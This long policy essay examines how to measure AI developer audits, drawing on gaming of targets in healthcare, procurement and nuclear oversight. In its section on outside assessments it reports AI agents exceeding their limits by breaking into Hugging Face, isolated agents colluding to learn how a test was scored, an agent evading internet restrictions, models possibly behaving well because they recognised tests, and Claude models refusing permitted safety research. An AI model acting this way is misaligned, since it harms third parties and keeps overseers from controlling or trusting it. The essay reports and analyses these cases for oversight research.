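Targets did reduce waiting times in England, at least for planned care. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared England with Scotland, which had not introduced the policy, and found that waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland. The University of Bristol's summary, *Do Waiting time targets work?*, adds that shorter waits fell too, although the policy did not focus on them. This suggests that hospitals did not merely rush through patients who were close to the limit, which would probably have kept others waiting longer. A follow-up, *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010), found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

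Both sets of findings can be right. Propper and colleagues studied average effects on planned care, which can hide serious harm at a few places. Bevan and Hood's most vivid examples come from ambulances, emergency departments and a single eye hospital. These examples of gaming don't show that targets always fail, because English patients were also waiting less.

Part of the explanation is probably that patients want shorter waits for their own sake. In the model, *p* is therefore large, so a strong reward can be worth some loss elsewhere. A completed audit has little value in itself, because the public wants what the auditor might discover, and that depends on work the target doesn't reward. A target for repairing serious problems within 60 days is closer to the English target, provided an outsider tests the repairs, because people would want those repairs even if nobody counted them.

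Propper and colleagues could answer the question only because Scotland had not adopted the policy. If every American state adopted the same targets for AI audits in the same year, researchers would have no state without the targets to use as a comparison.

### Why Chilean public bodies held fewer auctions

Audited organisations also adapt, even when nobody sets them a target. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied how audits affected purchasing by public bodies in Chile. These bodies can buy supplies by holding an auction or by giving a contract directly to a supplier. Auctions are more open, but they are more heavily regulated and have more steps.

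The researchers used a regression discontinuity, comparing bodies just on either side of a cut-off that affected their chance of an audit. Such bodies should otherwise be much alike, so a sharp difference between them is probably due to the audits. Audits reduced competition among suppliers and the use of auctions, and made small firms, local firms and existing suppliers more likely to win contracts.

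The auditors' procedures are one possible explanation. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and detected twice as many infractions in them, so auctions did no worse per check. If one check in 20 reveals a fault, a direct contract with 20 checks produces one finding on average and an auction with 40 checks produces two. An official can therefore reduce findings by holding fewer auctions, without following the rules more carefully.

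AI developers could respond in the same way. The invented developer's auditors discovered from its session logs that agents were opening the password store. A competitor that kept no logs would have avoided the finding. If the supervisor published the number of findings at each developer, the company with better records would look worse, and somebody there would eventually ask whether it needed to keep so many. They might also suggest a vaguer safety framework, which would give auditors less to fault.

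Reporting findings per check would remove some of this penalty, and so would counting missing records as a finding, with a serious one recorded if the auditor can't test an important control without them. The Chilean study doesn't show whether either change would have prevented the shift away from auctions, and nobody has tried them on AI developers. A company could respond to the rule on missing records by keeping huge, useless logs, so the supervisor would have to specify what an auditor must be able to find out from the records.

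### Distortions to expect in AI audits

In the table below, "documented" means that somebody has observed a similar response in another field. No AI audit programme has run long enough for anyone to observe these responses, so every entry in the last column is an inference.

| Target | Predictable distortion | Documented elsewhere? | What it might look like in AI audits (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
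| Audits completed | Shallow work | Yes: hurried interviews at the employment office | The auditor reads the policy but not the logs |
| Audits completed | Counting one job several times | Yes: the SEC's follow-on actions, though not shown to be deliberate | Separate "audits" of a model, its safeguards and its security |
| Problems found | Splitting findings | Partly: the SEC's separate filings, with no evidence of opportunism | One missing log becomes three findings, one for each department |
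| Problems found | Inflating the count with easy cases | Yes: the SEC's late-filing cases | Dozens of unsigned forms |
| Problems found | Companies give auditors less to fault | Yes: fewer auctions in Chile | Fewer records and vaguer safety frameworks |
| Problems fixed | Choosing easy problems | Yes: staff who helped the easiest jobseekers | Recommendations for work that the company has already scheduled |
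| Problems fixed | Early closure | Yes: burglaries cleared by doubtful confessions | The supervisor closes a finding before anybody tests the repair |
| Problems fixed | Late recording | Yes: police who recorded crimes only after solving them | The auditor records a problem once the company has nearly repaired it |

Some of these distortions would partly offset each other. An auditor rewarded for findings wants to record more of them, while a client that chooses its auditor wants fewer. Both might be satisfied with a moderate number of harmless findings.

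Rewarding both problems found and problems fixed could make matters worse, because trivial problems that a company can fix immediately would raise both figures, much as easy recommendations raise GAO's implementation rate.

### Counter-measures and how they fared

Publishing the parts of a total takes little effort, and the SEC has tried it. Its enforcement director disagreed with a number of Velikonja's observations, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015). But about a month after her draft circulated, the SEC began to report follow-on actions separately. *13 Observations about the SEC’s Enforcement Program* (Eisenberg, 2016) could therefore divide the 2015 total of 807 actions into 507 standalone actions and 300 others. Its first observation was still that the SEC had brought a record number of actions. The breakdown lets a careful reader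 make a fair comparison, but an agency or a journalist can still lead with the record total.

Velikonja argues that Congress should not threaten an agency's budget over year-to-year changes in its enforcement figures, and that someone outside the agency should choose and develop the measures. For AI audits, the legislature's own auditor could decide what counts as a completed audit or a verified fix. These are proposals, so their effects are unknown. An agency might also act with less urgency if its budget no longer depended on results.

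Independent checks have a better record. In a school experiment in Texarkana, private contractors were paid according to how much pupils' test scores improved. Campbell recounts that they taught the children the answers to questions from the final test, and that an outside evaluator discovered the cheating. The evaluation didn't prevent it, however. Random back-checks in Gujarat probably did more to prevent false reports, although the other reforms there also contributed.

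Many people recommend using several measures at once because they think it is hard to cheat on all of them. Campbell thought this would help, but he noted that Ridgway had doubted it in 1956. Soviet factories show why a single measure is risky. When planners set targets by weight, a nail factory had reason to make only large nails, and when they counted items, only small ones. If planners had used both measures, each trick would at least have hurt the factory on the other measure. But if a supervisor's budget still depends on one figure, its staff will probably pay little attention to the rest.

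The English government published its last star ratings in 2005 but continued to shorten the maximum wait. Dropping the summary score while keeping a target that patients cared about seems a sensible compromise. An AI supervisor could likewise set a deadline for repairing serious problems without combining all it knows about a developer into one grade.

Another option is to leave some measures unrewarded. Campbell observed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the city's voting figures, even though officials guarded the vote far more carefully. Jobs and power had long depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. In Gujarat, by contrast, paying auditors for accuracy went with more honest reports. The auditors did not know which readings somebody would repeat, so they could not easily improve their results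 without taking proper measurements. A supervisor can attach money to a measure like that with some confidence, but should be much more cautious about rewarding the number of findings, which an auditor can raise without doing any more inspection.

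## What outside assessments of AI developers have found and changed

Outsiders have already assessed frontier AI developers several times, so these measures can be tried on real cases. The assessments were much narrower than a full audit, and few published accounts describe a problem from its discovery to a tested fix.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed three of these arguments. The first review, METR (2025), covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions and answered follow-up questions. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably it could monitor the models, because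 a model might not reveal simple harmful reasoning. It recommended better incident tracking, more tests and filtering of training data. Anthropic revised its report several times during the review, so it may have fixed some problems before anyone could count them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It graded each issue as minor, significant or critical, and found no critical issues, which are those likely to affect the report's main conclusion. Its two major objections were that the model might have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, and that Anthropic's evidence about the limits of the model's abilities came mainly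 from a small survey of Anthropic staff.

METR lowered or dropped some of its concerns after private correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic had scanned the tasks it uses in training for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. METR first graded its concern about the scan as significant, then lowered it to minor after Anthropic sent more details, including that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks and that staff had then done basic checks of those tasks themselves. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do harmful side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

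#### Sixteen survey answers

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent, which would still be a cause for concern.

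Anthropic reported that none of the participating employees believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially answered differently, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. One of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet the threshold, and METR recorded the inaccurate summary as a significant issue.

METR's original review listed five significant and four minor issues. An updated version listed four significant and three minor ones, because METR expected Anthropic to revise its report. The drop from nine issues to seven doesn't mean that 22 per cent were fixed. METR removed the two issues in anticipation of the revisions, which would describe the survey more accurately without improving the survey itself. METR published both versions and recommended that readers use the original.

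METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. Counting those agreements would leave out METR's statement about the survey that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. A company deciding whether to release a new model can't have evidence from public use.

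It is too early to say whether Anthropic has acted on the criticism of its staff surveys. Both reviews containing this criticism cover reports that Anthropic wrote in February 2026, before it received either review. Models recognising tests is more likely to be a persistent problem, since METR raised a version of this concern in October 2025 and again five months later, although about a different model.

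### Tests of safeguards and monitoring

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, can find hazards directly, whereas reviewing a risk report mostly finds weaknesses in its argument. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Red-teaming findings are also easier to turn into verified fixes, because someone can repeat the attack after the repair.

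In 2025 the American and British governments' AI testing institutes tested safeguards on OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the companies reported repairs. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Early access gives a company more time to fix problems before release. When only the company has reported a repair, the finding is closed but the fix has not been verified.

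Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially often in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6. According to its review of Opus 4.6, METR objected that nobody had explained the change, then dropped the objection when Anthropic explained it privately. Checking an explanation is useful, but repeating AISI's tests would be better evidence that the change had worked.

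### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

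METR didn't discover the break-in, but the public learned much more about its scale because outsiders could see the records. What OpenAI changed because of METR's findings is less clear. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause began before METR published anything. OpenAI may have seen METR's findings earlier, but it also had to respond to its own investigation and a great deal of bad publicity.

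In September, another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India. A supervisor would need a list of the repairs made after July, and the result of an independent test of each, to tell whether one of them had failed or the agent had found a previously unnoticed weakness.

### The assessments compared

| Assessment | Access | Main finding | Change reported | Did an outsider check the change? |
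|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Unredacted drafts; answers to questions | Low risk, but possible overconfidence about monitoring | Anthropic revised the report | Yes, METR reviewed the revisions |
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6, 2026 | Unredacted report; a draft internal review; answers to questions | Very low risk, but weak evidence on two major points | Anthropic revised the report | Yes, METR reviewed a revised draft |
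| METR on automated research, 2026 | Survey questions; some internal monitoring results | Evidence inadequate; one survey answer misreported | Anthropic was to correct the summary | METR assumed the correction in advance |
| AISI on earlier Claude models | The models | Frequent refusals to help with safety research | Anthropic reported an improvement | METR checked the explanation |
| US and UK institutes on safeguards, 2025 | Models, including early versions of o3 | Weaknesses in safeguards | The companies reported repairs | Not established |
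| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's internal records | About 700 agents took part | OpenAI had already paused some training | Not established |

All six completed assessments in the table found something. The clearest cases of outsiders checking a change involved revisions to Anthropic's reports. These checks are useful because executives use such reports to decide whether a model is safe enough, but they don't test repaired safeguards.

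### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

None of the best-known incidents of 2026 became public because an outside assessor found it first.

| Incident | Who first made it public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The victim, on 16 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests, from April | Anthropic, on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported |
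| OpenAI agents probe American government websites over the summer | OpenAI, in September, as the Associated Press reported |
| An OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions, 20 September | OpenAI, in September |

The companies account for three of the four, but they may deserve less credit than this suggests. According to ITPro, the Hugging Face disclosure set off a wave of similar admissions, including one about an Australian government website. OpenAI has since been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intruders, some of the later disclosures might have come months later or not at all.

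We can't conclude that outside assessors have a detection rate of zero, because an assessor can only miss a problem that existed during the assessment and was within its scope. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in saying this, but the argument is sound.

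METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says the assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, before any of the incidents in the table. The incidents would count as missed problems only if the weaknesses behind them already existed in March and METR had agreed to look for them. Dated company records could show whether the weaknesses existed then, and a published statement of scope could show what METR had agreed to look for.

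The share of incidents that assessors discover also understates their contribution, because a vulnerability that an assessor finds and the company repairs in time never becomes an incident. The weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring may be an example. Incidents that victims, companies and assessors all missed are not counted either, which biases the share in the assessors' favor.

The number of incidents is in dispute. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. If OpenAI's staff discovered the other 79, victims would have discovered about 1 per cent of the company's incidents, not the 25 per cent suggested by the four incidents above. The court may establish how many of the 80 were serious and who discovered them.

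AISI published a report in August 2026 on agents that acted outside their instructions. To include findings like these in a fix rate, somebody would need to record which developer was responsible for each agent, what that developer changed and whether the behaviour stopped.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Since these incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun placing evaluators inside their companies. Both companies disagree with some of their critics about how much freedom the evaluators need.

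Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Six people got company computers, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

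Six months before these terms, Anthropic still had a general power to veto METR's review of its survey, which METR had said it wanted to remove. Anthropic neither used the veto nor redacted anything. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers, and organisations in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need its approval to publish.

Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text of reports.

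#### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a more limited programme, in which each of the four assessors has its own terms.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
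- METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

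The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and must approve Transluce's staff, though it may screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

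Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one, so the public will learn nothing directly from Transluce about the kind of model that went unnoticed before the Hugging Face break-in. The board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI will receive the full findings. Transluce's published terms do not require OpenAI to fix any problems Transluce finds or to let an outsider test the fixes.

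Suppose an engineer at the invented developer with the password store told the assessors that nobody reads the records of agents' visits. Under terms like Apollo's, the assessors could publish this only if the company formally confirmed it or they established it independently. If the company refused to confirm it, they could report the refusal and explain how it limited their conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

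Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. A supervisor could collect the same information from every embedded assessor. If a company granted 15 of 20 requests, readers would know something about the limits of the assessment even without seeing the confidential parts. But this share is easy to distort, because assessors may stop requesting access they expect the company to refuse.

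Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The reports from these pilots should give some evidence about access. Evidence about influence will come only later, from what the companies do with the findings.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

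OpenAI says all three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, an internal investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The company denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

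The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

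Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has declined to discuss the individual cases in detail. The three researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it signed the new agreement with METR in November. The agreement doesn't show whether their former colleagues still feel free to talk. Balesni said that some were afraid to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

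Fear among employees would distort the number of findings even if OpenAI's account is correct. Suppose an auditor usually makes ten findings at a company, four of them after tips from staff. If the tips stop, the auditor makes six findings, and the company appears to have become 40 per cent safer. An assessor should therefore report how many employees it asked to interview, how many agreed and whether a manager was present. A company could help by telling staff in writing what they may share with assessors, which would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

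### Who pays the assessors, and how many there are

A few small organisations, most of them non-profits, do much of this work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was partly money, since nobody had settled who would pay evaluators or how they could support themselves.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. But an unpaid assessor may still want to be invited back, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to being careful for that reason. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares audits that developers pay for to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the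 rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Central payment worked well in Gujarat, but it was combined there with random assignment and back-checks.

Money alone won't quickly produce more assessors. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge, and that those who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Miles Brundage hopes to work around the shortage with teams that combine, for example, people from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers and academics.

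Apollo's pilot took six people four months, or 24 person-months. Doing the same at five developers every year would take roughly 120 person-months, or ten people working full time, and would cover only one group of risks. A full audit would also need people who understand security, biology and corporate governance. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but each laboratory would then need its own team.

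METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and now has agreements with both companies. Its experience makes it a good choice each time, but any blind spot in its methods could affect all these assessments. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter suggesting that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. If some of those groups examined the same systems independently, a supervisor could compare their findings and begin to estimate what METR overlooks.

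## Risk reduced: judging a programme when serious harm is rare

Audits of frontier AI developers are supposed to prevent serious harm, so the best measure of a programme would be how much harm it prevented. Nobody can observe that directly, so a supervisor has to compare the harm that happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the audits. Catastrophes are so rare that this comparison is very uncertain.

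### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a state audits eight developers for three years and none of them causes a catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the audits worked, because 24 developer-years without a catastrophe would not be very surprising even if the danger were substantial.

If every developer has the same chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 24 developer-years is (1 − *p*)²⁴. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* only if it would make the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁴ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of 11.7 per cent. The rule of three approximates this by dividing 3 by the number of developer-years without a catastrophe, which gives 12.5 per cent.

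The clean record is therefore compatible with a risk of about 12 per cent per developer per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the eight would be 63 per cent every year. The true risk may be far lower, but three clean years can't show that it is. Ruling out smaller risks takes much longer:

| Yearly risk per developer to rule out | Clean developer-years needed | Years needed with eight developers |
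|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 24 | 3 |
| 5% | 60 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 300 | 37.5 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 375 |

When serious harm is rare, it is hard to tell a good programme from a useless one. Suppose that audits halve the yearly risk of a catastrophe at each developer from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which would be a great success. With eight developers, the chance of three years without a catastrophe is 62 per cent without audits and 79 per cent with them, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the audits work. There is also a 21 per cent chance that a catastrophe happens despite the audits and makes the successful programme look like a failure.

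The 12 per cent figure is too optimistic if the developers' risks are not independent. Developers hire from the same small pool of people, copy each other's training methods and use much of the same software, so one flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case where all eight are safe or unsafe together, three years provide only three observations, and the highest risk compatible with a clean record rises to 63 per cent.

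The models also change too fast for old data to be much use. If models became capable of helping with a devastating cyberattack only in the third year, the first two years are irrelevant to that danger, and the eight remaining developer-years can't rule out a yearly risk of 31 per cent. When the developers release more capable models the following year, the count for those models starts again from zero.

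### No comparison group

Researchers could learn more from a few years of data if they had similar developers without audits for comparison. *Measuring the effects of financial sector supervision* (Hilbers, Raaijmakers and colleagues, 2013), a Dutch central bank working paper, describes the ideal study, in which researchers assign institutions at random to two groups, supervise only one group more closely, and measure both before and after. It also cites a five-point scale for the quality of such evidence, which gives the lowest score to a study with none of these features. A report that nothing terrible has happened since the audits began would probably score at or near the bottom.

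The California study of workplace inspections could compare inspected firms with uninspected ones, but Illinois will audit every developer above its revenue threshold. Smaller companies are a poor comparison because they generally have less money to train very capable models. A supervisor could deliberately leave some large developers unaudited, but it would have to explain why to the public. The unaudited companies would also hear about the audits and might improve their practices in case they were audited next, as Hilbers and colleagues warn about financial firms. The two groups would then look similar even if the audits had worked.

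A supervisor of AI developers could randomise something less drastic, such as which safety practices auditors examine first. If companies then fixed more problems in the practices examined early, the audits would probably be the cause. But this would measure the audits' effect on ordinary problems, not on catastrophes.

Some successes will also stay secret. Hilbers and colleagues give the example of a supervisor that rescues a financial institution from insolvency. Announcing the rescue would show that supervision works, but it might frighten the customers of other institutions and undo the benefit. An AI supervisor that prevented the theft of a model might keep quiet to avoid showing other thieves where to look.

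Researchers often study only whether companies follow the rules, which is understandable given these difficulties. Hilbers and colleagues cite a review of 69 international studies of supervision, more than half of which examined compliance without considering the effects on society.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators also have to judge safety without waiting for accidents. Since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme that looks for precursors, events that could have led to reactor core damage. Plants report faults and unusual events, and NRC staff discard those that clearly don't matter. They then use computer models of the plants to estimate how close each remaining event came to an accident.

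The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that the calculation depends on what happened. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, staff calculate the chance that core damage would follow, given that disturbance and any equipment that failed. If equipment was merely out of order, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The agency uses the same probabilities to colour-code its inspection findings:

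| Chance of core damage | Colour of finding | Status as a precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Green | Not a precursor |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | White | Precursor |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow | Precursor |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Red | Important precursor; "significant" from 1 in 1,000 |

Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024 (Hunter 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). NRC staff screened out 141 at the first stage and found nine accident precursors among the other 24. They identified a tenth from an inspection finding about an event for which the plant hadn't filed such a report. In one case, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power in July and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators started. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

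Even these carefully calculated events are awkward to count. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a higher estimated chance of core damage, 6 in a million, but did not count as a precursor because the NRC uses a higher threshold for disturbances at some plants, and Waterford's was 18 in a million. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, one faulty emergency generator counted as two precursors because it affected two reactors.

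The total also doesn't show how much the events differ in risk. Hunter reports 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65 per cent of the combined risk. The average risk of those two was about 67 times that of the other 72. The NRC therefore also publishes an index that adds up the risk from all precursors, so that one serious event can count for more than a dozen minor ones.

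#### What the trend can prove

Neither the number of precursors nor the index showed a statistically significant trend over the decade. Hunter concludes from the absence of any significant increase that the NRC's oversight remains effective, but the data don't establish this. With an average of 7.4 precursors a year, chance would often produce a year with five or ten, so a moderate change in safety could easily go unnoticed. Sixteen precursors in the latest three years involved emergency diesel generators, equalling the highest three-year total in the programme's history, and even that rise was not statistically significant over the decade. The trend might also have been flat even if oversight had made no difference.

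The improvement is clear over a longer period. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that precursors per year have fallen by about 60 per cent in 25 years. Unplanned reactor shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s. The NRC's staff used these trends to support changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent, while keeping at least two resident inspectors at every plant and still covering every area of inspection.

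The trends are good evidence that American plants have become safer, but not that they would stay safer with fewer inspections, because the inspections may have helped make them safer. King attributes much of a similar fall in serious findings to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. Those modifications should keep working whoever inspects the plant, but maintenance might become less careful if inspectors came less often.

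#### Precursors in AI

AI supervisors could adopt near-miss analysis. At the invented developer, AI agents opened a password store in 20 of 500 sessions, but nobody stole anything. An analyst would ask what else would have had to fail for serious harm to occur. Suppose anyone misusing the passwords would have had to get past two more controls, each of which stops nine attempts in ten. The chance of serious harm per attempt would then be 1 in 100.

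That calculation is much less reliable than the NRC's. Engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable data on controls for AI agents. Unlike a pump, an agent may also try to defeat the controls, and one that can get round the first may well be able to get round the next. Multiplying the two probabilities would then badly understate the danger. For now, an AI supervisor would do better to grade near misses by how many independent controls were left, without claiming to know the probability of a catastrophe.

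### When nearly every indicator is green

The NRC also grades plants on routine performance through its Reactor Oversight Process. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* describes quarterly grades based on 17 indicators and on inspectors' findings in seven areas. The indicators include unplanned shutdowns and the reliability of warning sirens. The plants report the figures, and inspectors stationed there verify them. The advocacy group thinks this is a clear improvement on the previous system, which graded plants only every 18 to 24 months and in very broad categories.

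Almost every grade is green, the best one. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) found that only 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports from 2001 to 2005, about half of one per cent, were not green. Four of the 15 indicators then in use had always been green at every plant. At 46 of the 103 plants, every indicator had always been green, so the colours did not distinguish those plants from one another.

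No plant reported a yellow or red indicator in those five years, but inspectors issued seven yellow findings and five red ones, which suggests that the plants were not all safe. One red finding concerned Davis-Besse in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. In the NRC's *External Stakeholder Survey Results*, one respondent complained that the indicators had given the agency "GREEN-colored glasses". GAO concluded that the oversight process as a whole could be better at spotting early signs of decline.

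The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs nuclear plants, replied to the same survey that the indicators motivated companies to improve, and it listed several that were getting better across the industry. Both replies may be right. An indicator can lead poor performers to improve until nearly every plant passes. After that it no longer helps rank the plants, but it can still serve as a warning if one gets much worse.

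Companies also have strong reasons to keep their findings green. Industry officials told GAO that a single white finding could put a plant in the bottom quarter, so companies work hard to dispute the grade. At the plants GAO reviewed, deciding how significant a serious finding was took from 24 to more than 200 days.

Twenty years later, the grades are still bunched at the top. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 90 of 95 reactors in the best category for 2025 and the other five in the second best. The number in the top category could rise further without any change in safety, because the Commission has decided that a white finding will no longer affect a plant's category if the company found the problem itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Inspectors will still follow up these findings. The NRC's staff had also planned a new set of indicators,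 but King explains that they dropped them after deciding they would bring less benefit than expected.

An AI supervisor could avoid some of this by publishing the measurements behind the colours. Suppose a developer gets a green grade if attackers get past its safeguards in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. Developers with rates of 4.8 per cent and 0.1 per cent would both be green, though attacks on the first succeed 48 times as often. If every developer came to score close to zero, the supervisor would need a harder test.

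The NRC also grades its own oversight with colours. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that 12 of 17 measures were green. The other five covered completed inspections, published reports or staffing, and Aird attributes most of those shortfalls to a government shutdown. The NRC has one of the most sophisticated measures of near misses in any industry, but it still judges its own performance partly by whether inspections took place.

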